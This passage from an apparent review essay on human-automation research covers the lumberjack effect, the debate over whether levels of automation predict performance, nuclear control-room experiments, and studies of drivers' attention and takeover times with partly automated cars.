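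People whose system classified vessels for them showed no loss of situation awareness or return-to-manual performance compared with people who had no automation. But they were less likely to notice the failure than people who received recommendations, and immediately after the failure they classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked unaided. They seem to have had more trouble detecting the fault, the first of Endsley's two parts, than doing the work once they knew about it. An alert could help people notice a fault if the system can detect it.

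*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, in which 204 students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close to each other (a conflict). For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

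Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a delay of about half a standard deviation, which is a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. They did not themselves miss significantly more of these conflicts. Students with the less automated version intervened more often when the aircraft were not in conflict.

Twelve seconds may be harmless when a controller has minutes to separate two aircraft, but a car at motorway speed covers more than 300 metres in that time.

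Griffiths and colleagues also tested a common explanation for poor recovery, that automation leaves people with too little to do. Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was higher than usual for them, even with the more automated version. Greater fatigue also went with worse results overall. Their previous experiment had found that rising trust slowed people down, but this one did not, and rising trust went with better accuracy when they combined the two groups. Students again responded more slowly with more automation, but the cause is still unclear.

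### What the experiments imply for the middle levels

Several of these researchers recommended a middle arrangement. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, for example, 36 people controlled a simulated robotic arm. Automation at later stages steadily improved their performance while it worked but led to severe losses when it failed, so the study favoured a medium stage. This advice appears to contradict the suspicion that intermediate levels cause accidents.

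The contradiction arises because "full automation" has two meanings. In the laboratory, participants had to take over when the system failed, even if it had been doing everything. A Level 4 car performs its own fallback, which no system in these experiments did. The most automated experimental conditions were closer to a very capable Level 2 car, or to a Level 3 car that fails without an alert.

The experiments therefore suggest that failures do more harm as the degree of automation rises, as long as a person has to recover from them. They do not show that the middle levels are worst. On the SAE scale, a person is needed as the backup up to and including Level 3. If the laboratory pattern carries over to driving, the greatest difficulty should come at the last level that relies on a person, and a basic driver aid should cause less trouble than a system that does nearly everything. Level 4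 removes this problem, but a Level 4 car can still crash for other reasons.

Onnasch and colleagues also found no degree of automation below which it brought benefits without drawbacks. They doubted the simple rule that medium automation is best, and advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a person taking over poorly would have serious consequences.

Risk depends on how often failures happen as well as how much harm each one does. If a new system fails a tenth as often as the old one but each failure does twice as much harm, total harm from failures falls by 80%. Laboratory experiments cannot show how often automation fails in real use, because researchers decide when it fails. In the air traffic experiment, the automation missed one conflict in five, far more than anyone would accept from equipment in use.

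In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operator is to be aware of what matters and able to take over. Better technology can therefore make failures rarer but harder to handle. Whether accidents become more or less common depends on which effect is larger.

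Training is another difference between the laboratory and ordinary use. Pak (2026) points out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in bounded tasks, and that nobody knows whether it holds for untrained people using generative AI. Even the students in the air traffic experiment had instruction and half an hour of manual practice before they used the automation. Drivers have far more practice at driving, but many have never practised taking over from a system that has just failed.

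## The dispute over whether levels predict performance

If the lumberjack effect holds generally, a designer who knows a system's degree of automation can predict how people will perform when the automation works and when it fails. In 2017 and 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an exchange on whether levels can be used to make such predictions. David Kaber, who had run the moving-box experiment with Endsley in the 1990s, wrote the opening article, and other researchers replied.

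Kaber thought that level frameworks described systems better than they predicted what people would do with them. Individual experiments had given inconsistent results, often in artificial tasks, and designers have little use for a description that nobody can connect to observed performance. He suspected that the frameworks relied too heavily on models of how one person processes information and left out teamwork and trust. He still wanted to repair the levels rather than abandon them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), he explained that a more detailed framework would set out what each level implies for people's performance, workload and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions.

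His example was the SAE scale. According to EE World's summary of the exchange, Kaber's Level 3 would involve the person more in navigation and in monitoring both the surroundings and the system. This would be a large change, because SAE's Level 3 is the first at which the person can stop watching the road.

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that more detailed levels would help. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that finer levels need even more data on human performance. They quoted researcher Harold Price's 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would. They thought that, after 65 years of research, the concept itself was more likely to be at fault.

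### Dividing the work or doing it together

Other critics reject the idea behind the levels, however detailed. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop debating levels of autonomy. During a mission, a machine may perform some functions alone while a person controls others, so one system can be at several levels at once. The board wanted designers to consider how people of different ranks share decisions with machines, how this changes during a mission, and the trade-offs of each arrangement.

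Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and their colleagues have developed the argument furthest. A level scale treats a task as a quantity of work divided between person and machine, with the machine's share growing at each level. In their view, people and machines mostly work interdependently, so what one can do depends on what the other is doing. Giving a function to a machine also creates new work, because someone has to monitor the machine, anticipate its next step and correct it.

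How well a person and a machine perform a task together depends on more than how they divide it. Each must be able to tell what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and redirect or stop it. Johnson and his colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. In their method, coactive design, designers list who can perform each part of a task, who could help, and what each would have to observe, predict or direct. At level 6 of the 1978 scale, a person has time to veto an action, but the scale does not specify what the person needs to know to use the veto well.

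A single level of automation is hard to assign to flying an airliner because its tasks are automated to different degrees. The pilot may steer by hand, following cues from the flight director, while the autothrottle controls the engines and the flight management system supplies the route. An average level would describe none of these tasks. The pilot needs to know which mode the autothrottle is in, whether it will add thrust when the nose comes up, and how to override it.

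Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. These airlines learned from experience that the levels assumed a linear hierarchy that did not exist, so they let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. The workshop is only an anecdote, but the airlines' experience is stronger evidence because they had tried to use levels in daily operations.

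A defender of levels could reply that each function should have its own level, as in the LOAT. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply and argued that with enough separate scales, researchers can describe every system accurately but may end up with a theory of unique cases that offers designers no general predictions. The interdependence approach has the same limitation, because it helps designers ask better questions about a particular task but does not predict how often people will fail at it.

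### Control-room crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning's strongest evidence came from nuclear control rooms. They first re-examined the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis and picked out the four whose participants were not students. With more automation, routine performance improved in one, worsened in another and did not change in the other two. Three of the four had results for situation awareness, and none showed a loss. The samples were small, though. Endsley later pointed out that one experiment had six participants and another had three at each level.

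Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reanalysed four simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. One, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified by level of automation. To check these classifications, Jamieson and Skraaning counted how often and for how long automatic devices were active and subtracted the work that operators did by hand. Almost any classification of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. This suggests that the level of automation is hard to measure for a whole control room, though it may still be clear for a single function.

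In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers used performance data, video, interviews and an expert observer's judgments to look for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases for closer examination, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

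The other two studies, both from 2002, were controlled experiments on computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. The table compares their results with the lumberjack effect.

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Experiment in a French simulator | Experiment in a Norwegian simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Better | Not measured |
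| Performance after a failure | Worse | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | No significant effect | Better |

The French experiment is weaker evidence about professional crews than it may seem. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in their summary, but elsewhere in the same presentation they say that most were engineers and that the participants worked alone.

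The Norwegian experiment became central to the dispute after Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Each crew used the procedures at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. During one part of the scenario, a test of the plant's pressure relief system, a valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Two later disturbances, the second an automatic shutdown of the reactor, made the fault matter again.

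More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness scores rose, contrary to the lumberjack effect. But at higher degrees of automation, the operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more out-of-the-loop difficulties.

### Whether the experiment was a fair test

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues agreed that researchers needed more studies with professionals but raised five objections to this one.

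Most importantly, a valve had failed, not the procedure system. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. An aid that keeps working while the plant has a fault might well help people manage the fault, and a more automated one might help more. On this reading, the result does not contradict the lumberjack effect.

Their second objection was to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of what was happening at the time.

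Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the lumberjack effect.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%. This partly answers the objection about sample size, but power depends on the size of the effect one hopes to detect, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect.

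*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In laboratory experiments, automation usually just stops working or misses something for no apparent reason. In real accidents, automation may work as designed but act on bad information. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter led the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 to reduce thrust too early on the approach to Amsterdam, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. For the crew, this was an automation failure, even though the faulty part was a sensor.

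This article drew fifteen commentaries. Endsley accepted in hers that the stuck valve was a representative failure, disagreeing with Wickens and colleagues on their most important point. She supported their other objections and added that crews who had already seen one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had randomised the order of the conditions. Some crews never found the solution, and others found it at very different points, which would be odd if the crews had learned what to expect.

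Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% of which, by her count, involved lost awareness or out-of-the-loop problems. This is good evidence that experienced professionals have such problems outside the laboratory. It cannot show that more automation makes these problems more common, because the list leaves out the flights on which automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

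The psychologist Shayne Loft shared the doubts about the awareness measure and thought the operators' complaints should be taken seriously, since experts often know when a task is nearing the limit of what they can handle. But he also agreed that researchers had defined failure too narrowly. In the Norwegian experiment, only the crews' own ratings support the lumberjack effect in professional crews, but the experiment is too small and too different from the original ones to refute the effect.

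### Levels as a language and a design aid

Few defenders of levels claim that a level alone can predict performance. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which functions to automate and when to change the level during a task. Slides on a NASA site reduce the four stages to two, assessing a situation and deciding what to do about it. They also recommend showing people what the automation is doing and why (transparency) to limit the harm when a highly automated system fails.

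Another defence of levels is that they give engineers, psychologists and regulators common terms. Someone has to decide early in a project what the machine will do and what people will do, and a scale makes the alternatives easy to list and compare. Kaber would use levels for this early decision and then turn to other methods, including coactive design, as the design develops. This is sensible, because whether a person must approve a machine's decisions or can only veto them matters even if nobody can predict the exact effect.

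Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that a tool that predicted performance poorly could be so useful, especially in safety-critical work. Levels can also narrow a designer's attention. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

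Sheridan, who had helped create the 1978 scale, wrote in the exchange that a science of dividing functions between people and machines might be unachievable, and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

### Two attempts at repair

A human factors team at Airbus Defence and Space in Germany proposed a new framework in 2024, after using several older ones in its own projects. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* keeps the four stages of the 2000 model but gives each the same six levels, from 0 to 5. Each number therefore has the same general meaning at every stage, unlike in the LOAT. The table shows these meanings and how they apply to carrying out an action.

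| Level | General meaning | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No support | Person does everything |
| 1 | Low support | Person starts the action and does most of it |
| 2 | High support | System performs the whole sequence; person must be ready to intervene immediately |
| 3 | Supervised | System performs the sequence; person must intervene within a reasonable time when prompted |
| 4 | Monitorable | System performs the sequence; person can watch and interrupt |
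| 5 | Fully automated | System starts and performs the sequence; person can neither watch nor interrupt |

GALA's Levels 2 and 3 specify what the person must do, which the LOAT does not. The difference between them is close to the difference between SAE's Levels 2 and 3, so GALA could distinguish two cars that have almost the same profile on the LOAT.

GALA also allows levels to change during a shift. In the Airbus team's example, an arrival manager in normal traffic might suggest that an aircraft lose two minutes (C2) and leave the controller to give the instructions (D0). In heavier traffic, it could select an instruction that takes effect unless the controller vetoes it (C3), and send the aircraft its arrival time directly while the controller monitors (D4).

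A decision tree and a set of questions help designers choose each level. But the levels would still not capture some differences that matter in practice. For example, the SESAR project's two arrival managers would probably both be at C2, although one gives rough advice and the other gives exact instructions. The Airbus team described its framework as an initial version and planned to improve its predictions with empirical data. GALA classifies systems more clearly, but that was only part of what Kaber had asked for.

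A different repair replaces the steps with a continuous number. Braun, Flad and Hohmann, in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, wanted to include systems in which a driver and a machine work the same control at once. They measure how far the automation narrows the range of actions that the driver can easily take:

α = 1 − ζₐ / ζₘ

Here ζₘ is the range of easy options in manual driving and ζₐ is the range with automation. α is 0 if the automation changes nothing and 1 if it leaves the driver no choice.

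Their example is a car approaching a stationary one from 150 metres away. At 100 metres the accelerator pedal begins to push back against the driver's foot. At 50 metres the car begins to brake gently, and at 30 metres it makes an emergency stop whatever the driver does. The average α over the whole approach is 0.56. Doubling the pedal force raises the average to 0.57, and starting the doubled force at 130 metres raises it to 0.64.

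The measure ranks the three systems sensibly, but its values depend on where the averaging starts. If the approach began at 200 metres, with the extra 50 metres driven by hand, the first system's average would fall from 0.56 to 0.42 without any change to the car. Braun and colleagues also limited the measure to the actions available to the driver and excluded the psychological reasons for choosing them. The measure can therefore show how much a system restricts a driver, but not whether the driver will notice that the system has failed.

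### What each side would accept as a test

Jamieson and Skraaning have said they would change their minds if supporters of the lumberjack effect demonstrated it with professionals in realistic settings, or revised the model so that it no longer predicts the same pattern everywhere. The objections from Wickens and colleagues imply that, in such an experiment, researchers would have to make the aid itself fail, measure performance before and after the failure, test whether operators know the current state of the plant, and include enough crews to detect a difference that would matter.

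A single study could meet these demands. Licensed crews could use a procedure system at several degrees of automation, and on rare occasions the system could skip a step or report a valve as closed when it was open. Bayesian statistics, which Loft suggests, would help to interpret the result because they can measure how strongly the data favour no effect over a real one. The practical obstacle is recruiting enough crews. In Endsley's view, the lumberjack effect means that more automation makes problems more likely but does not cause them every time, so a few crews who cope well would not refute it.

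Researchers who think in terms of interdependence would probably also want to compare two systems at the same level. One would show operators what it was doing and what it would do next, and let them redirect it easily. The other would offer only the control that its level requires. If operators recovered much better with the first system, a designer could not have predicted either group's performance from the level alone.

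## What drivers do when the car steers and controls its speed

Drivers of partly automated cars may not perform the role that the SAE level gives them. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) therefore classifies driving by who is steering, who is controlling the speed and how closely the driver is watching the road at a given moment. Two people using the same Level 2 system can then be in different states if one watches the road all the time and the other looks up between messages.

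Lu and colleagues also mentioned the suspicion that the intermediate levels of automation are the most dangerous. Those who suspect this assume that drivers' attention drifts once the car both steers and controls its speed.

### What changes when the car also steers

With adaptive cruise control, the driver still has to steer, which keeps their eyes on the road. A person who steers by hand has to look ahead and correct the wheel at least every three seconds, according to research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014). When the car also steers, the driver can look away for much longer before anything goes wrong.

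The review compared manual driving, adaptive cruise control and "highly automated driving", which covered any system that steers and controls speed at the same time. The last column below therefore mixes systems now classed as Level 2 with more capable ones.

| Measure | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Steering and speed automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload reported by drivers (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
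| Tasks completed on a screen in the car (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

On both measures, adaptive cruise control was much closer to manual driving than to driving with automated steering. The second row shows how much drivers could do when an experimenter gave them a task, which may be more than they would choose to do.

Drivers with either kind of automation could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they had a reason to look for objects around them, but they were less aware if they did something unrelated to driving.

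### Looking away at Level 2

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, examined Level 2 separately. Their meta-analysis combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on roads or test tracks and 22 in simulators. The effects below are in standardised units, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

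| Measure | Samples | Size of effect | With Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 | More |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | More |
| Doing other tasks, in simulators | 3 | 0.76 | More |
| Doing other tasks, in real cars | 7 | 0.11 | No significant difference |
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 | No significant difference |

The gaze result is the strongest. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver might be checking the system, but drivers also looked more at other places off the road (0.40). Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on gaze, and the effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real cars.

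Individual studies still disagreed. Gonçalves and colleagues (2020) found no difference in how much drivers concentrated on the road ahead. Gaspar and Carney (2019) observed ten drivers over five days and found that they looked away for about the same total time on average with and without Level 2, but the longest times occurred with Level 2. This difference can be missed in an average, and long glances matter most for safety. NHTSA's guidelines for screens in cars limit a single glance to two seconds and all the glances a task requires to a total of 12 seconds.

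A Level 2 car keeps steering and following traffic while the driver looks away, so looking away more does not necessarily lead to more crashes. The danger is that the driver may be looking away when the system makes a mistake.

### Phones, screens and mental workload

The evidence that Level 2 drivers do things other than driving more often, such as texting or using a screen, is weaker. The overall effect depends largely on three simulator samples, and people may behave differently when a crash cannot hurt them. The seven samples from real cars showed no significant increase. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, so including unpublished studies might reduce the overall effect.

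Their finding on workload seems to conflict with the earlier review by de Winter and colleagues, in which drivers reported about half as much workload when the car steered and controlled its speed. But that comparison used only questionnaires, drew mostly on simulator studies and included systems that did not need constant supervision. Supervising a Level 2 system may take about as much effort as driving.

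Results for workload also depended on how it was measured. In one common test, a driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Reactions were slightly slower with Level 2 (0.13), which would normally mean a higher workload, but a bored driver might also react slowly. Questionnaires showed no significant difference overall, but they showed a clearly lower workload with Level 2 (0.58) in experiments that gave drivers an extra task in both modes.

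Vasta and Biondi suggested that drivers look away because supervising bores them and they want more to do. This is plausible, but we would then expect their workload to be lower, and on average it was not. They might look away simply because the car stays in its lane when they do.

### Weeks and months of use

Most of these studies lasted less than three hours, which is too short for drivers to develop habits. Vasta and Biondi also summarised several that recorded people for weeks or longer. Dunn and colleagues (2021) followed two groups for at least a year. The 30 drivers in one group looked away from the road more with Level 2 and were more likely to do things that needed their eyes or hands. The 120 drivers in the other group showed no difference in either.

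Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, these drivers looked away from the road more often and for more time in total, and their longest glances away were longer. They were also more likely to browse on a phone, though they did not do non-driving visual tasks more often overall. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks. These drivers did not handle their phones more with Level 2 automation at first, but they did later, which may have been because they had become familiar with it.

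Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive for at least 40 minutes a day over six to eight weeks. The drivers did other tasks with their hands about as often with Level 2 as without it. They did these tasks less when they could choose the mode than when the researchers chose it, so assigning people to use automation may itself affect how they behave.

Two shorter studies had similar findings to Reagan's. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) and Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that drivers experienced with Level 2 paid more attention to other tasks while using it than inexperienced drivers did. Tests of first-time users may therefore overstate how well drivers supervise the car after months of ownership.

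Recordings of everyday driving have a different problem, because drivers decide when to switch the system on. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which 29 people could use adaptive cruise control whenever they liked. They used it less in complex conditions such as heavy traffic and roadworks. If people treat Level 2 the same way, recordings with the system on come disproportionately from easy stretches of road, where drivers may look away more whether or not the system is on. In that case, the automation may have caused only part of the difference that Noble and colleagues observed.

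### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road may not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) described three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system. The main result concerns the 76 drivers in two of those experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed how these 76 responded in the final seconds.

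Each participant sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo that followed another car along a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. Sixty participants had classroom training beforehand and 16 had written instructions. The researchers told all of them to supervise continuously and gave examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane.

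A test leader watched each driver on video and sent a reminder to the instrument display after long or repeated glances away. If the driver ignored it, a stronger reminder followed, such as a sound or a red icon. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They received a message after five seconds with their hands off and a sound after ten.

After half an hour without a problem, drivers encountered an obstacle in their lane, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. They could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it until that car suddenly changed lanes, about three seconds or 60 metres before the obstacle. The Volvo did not brake or warn them.

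Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. None of the 21 braked, about half never started to steer, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. But the crash rate was 30% among drivers who had to hold the wheel and 26% among the others, and holding it did not make them steer earlier. Drivers also hit the inflatable car and the garbage bag at almost the same rate, so they were not simply deciding that a bag was safe to hit.

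These drivers probably expected the car to deal with the obstacle, despite the instructions. Nearly all of those who crashed said so afterwards. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the system's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But the drivers reported their trust after the event, so the outcome could have affected their answers.

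Pipkorn and colleagues suggested how expecting the car to brake could delay a driver's response. An obstacle ahead grows larger in the driver's view, and a person driving by hand brakes or steers when it grows faster than expected. Someone who expects the car to brake would tolerate more of this growth before acting. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, discusses another possibility, that drivers lose the link between eyes and hands when the car steers. In manual driving, where a person looks helps guide their steering.

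Tivesten and colleagues (2019), cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Long delays in responding to reminders were also associated with crashing. A system that tracked attention throughout a trip might therefore identify some of the drivers at risk, even though almost every driver was looking at the road in the last two seconds.

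The 28% figure comes from one kind of event on a track with no other traffic, so it is not an estimate of how often Level 2 drivers crash. All 76 participants used the system, so there was no comparison with manual drivers facing the same obstacle. But the experiment does show that a driver can be looking at a hazard, with hands on the wheel, and still not respond in time.

Pipkorn and colleagues expected that an alert would make drivers respond earlier, and a later track experiment supports this. Drivers in that experiment used a system they did not have to supervise, and the system issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. All of the drivers took over and none crashed.

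### How long a takeover takes

At Level 3, researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they use different endpoints. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) preferred to stop at the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

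Drivers need longer to understand the scene than to touch the wheel. Reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex, and Liang and colleagues cite studies in which it took about the same time in different traffic situations. The time needed to decide whether to brake or change lanes varies with the situation, because the driver has to locate the hazard and check whether the next lane is free. Drivers can take even their first deliberate action before they have understood all this, so measuring takeover time up to that action may also underestimate how long they need.

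Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, measured under different conditions. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the critical event if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

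The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds for Level 2 and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above. Much of the difference is probably because Level 2 drivers were supposed to be watching the road. The shorter time does not mean Level 2 is safer, because an average takeover time cannot include drivers who never respond, like about half of those who crashed on the track in Sweden.

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, and alerts its driver seven seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. The stopped vehicle is then about 233 metres ahead. If the car maintains its speed until the driver acts, the distances are as follows.

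| Driver | Time to first action | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across the studies | 2.7 seconds | 90 m | 143 m |
| Average with a handheld device | 3.6 seconds | 120 m | 113 m |
| Slow driver | 6 seconds | 200 m | 33 m |

Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, would stop the car in about 69 metres. The average driver and the one with a handheld device could both stop in time, but the slow driver would hit the stopped vehicle at about 87 km/h. A takeover time of six seconds is slow but realistic. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015), listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers with ten seconds' warning took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to take over.

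Average takeover times alone are therefore a poor guide to safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, noted that individual drivers could have taken much longer than their group's average and that collisions are outliers among takeover times. They also stressed that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

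In studies that compared the two directly, holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, which suggests that practice helps. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to an alert with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though few studies made this comparison. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

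Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver could not respond sooner or had no reason to hurry.

Liang and colleagues found that the warnings recommended in experiments ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where both the recommended warning and the time drivers took to act were reported, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to act, which left another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre. A seven-second warning is a common choice for distracted drivers, but Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given this much warning still had low situation awareness. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably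 avoid* argues that unexpected failures may leave drivers no time to regain awareness.

Earlier warnings help only up to a point, because a driver who can't yet see a problem may take the alert for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a safety margin. A driver holding a phone in heavy traffic would get an earlier alert than one watching an empty road. This could work well for a motorway exit or roadworks on the map, but the car cannot give ten seconds' warning of something it detects only five seconds ahead.

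It is also unclear how well these times apply to real cars, because only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used one. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers who were ready to intervene, so owners who have spent an hour watching films may respond more slowly.

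### Cameras, alerts and how drivers adapt

Carmakers monitor drivers mainly with a sensor in the steering wheel, which can detect whether the driver is holding or turning it, and a camera, which can follow the driver's eyes and head. The Volvo experiments suggest that reminders based on either can change drivers' behavior, since drivers looked at the road and held the wheel as asked. The experiments do not show that reminders prevent crashes.

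Holding the wheel may help more in other emergencies. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands on the wheel, which led to more successful interventions. A driver already holding the wheel might feel a steering error and correct it by reflex, but cannot feel a stationary object ahead because it does not move the wheel.

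Drivers also learn to get around monitoring systems. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) discusses interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) with 103 users of Tesla's systems. The users reported that the check for hands on the wheel was easy to bypass, and that some drivers knowingly broke the rules. Others misunderstood the check or used the automation in unsafe conditions because they did not know its limits.

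The check for hands on the wheel also caused problems for attentive drivers. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user described resting a hand on the wheel when the system warned that no hand was there and then switched itself off. Another received the same kind of warning whether or not their hands were on the wheel. Such false alarms could teach people to tug the wheel without thinking about the road. These interviews show that such problems occur but not how common they are.

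A camera measures attention more directly and doesn't require the driver to tug the wheel. Liang and colleagues called gaze a strong predictor of how late a driver will respond, but they rated the evidence as still emerging and noted that poor lighting or a blocked view can interfere with the camera. They considered sensors in the wheel and pedals better established for predicting takeover time, though these mainly show whether a driver is physically ready to act.

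Neither kind of sensor can detect what a driver believes about the car. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* lists misunderstandings of what a system can do and confusion about which mode it is in as common problems with Level 2. A driver with either problem could watch the road constantly and pass every check.

Experiencing failures can correct drivers' excessive trust, but it has drawbacks. One Tesla user in the interviews said their car had braked from 80 miles per hour to about 40 on a clear road for no reason, and that they then avoided the system for about a month. Pipkorn and colleagues suggested that drivers might steer more often, and trust the system less, if it kept the car less precisely in its lane. Drivers could then supervise the system better, although they would also have more errors to correct.

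Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs an active driver to lead and share control. The second option is hard to achieve with a hands-free Level 2 system, because drivers have little reason to feel in charge of a car that seems to do everything. A Level 3 system meets the first option only until it issues a takeover request.

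## Two investigated crashes: Tempe and Mountain View

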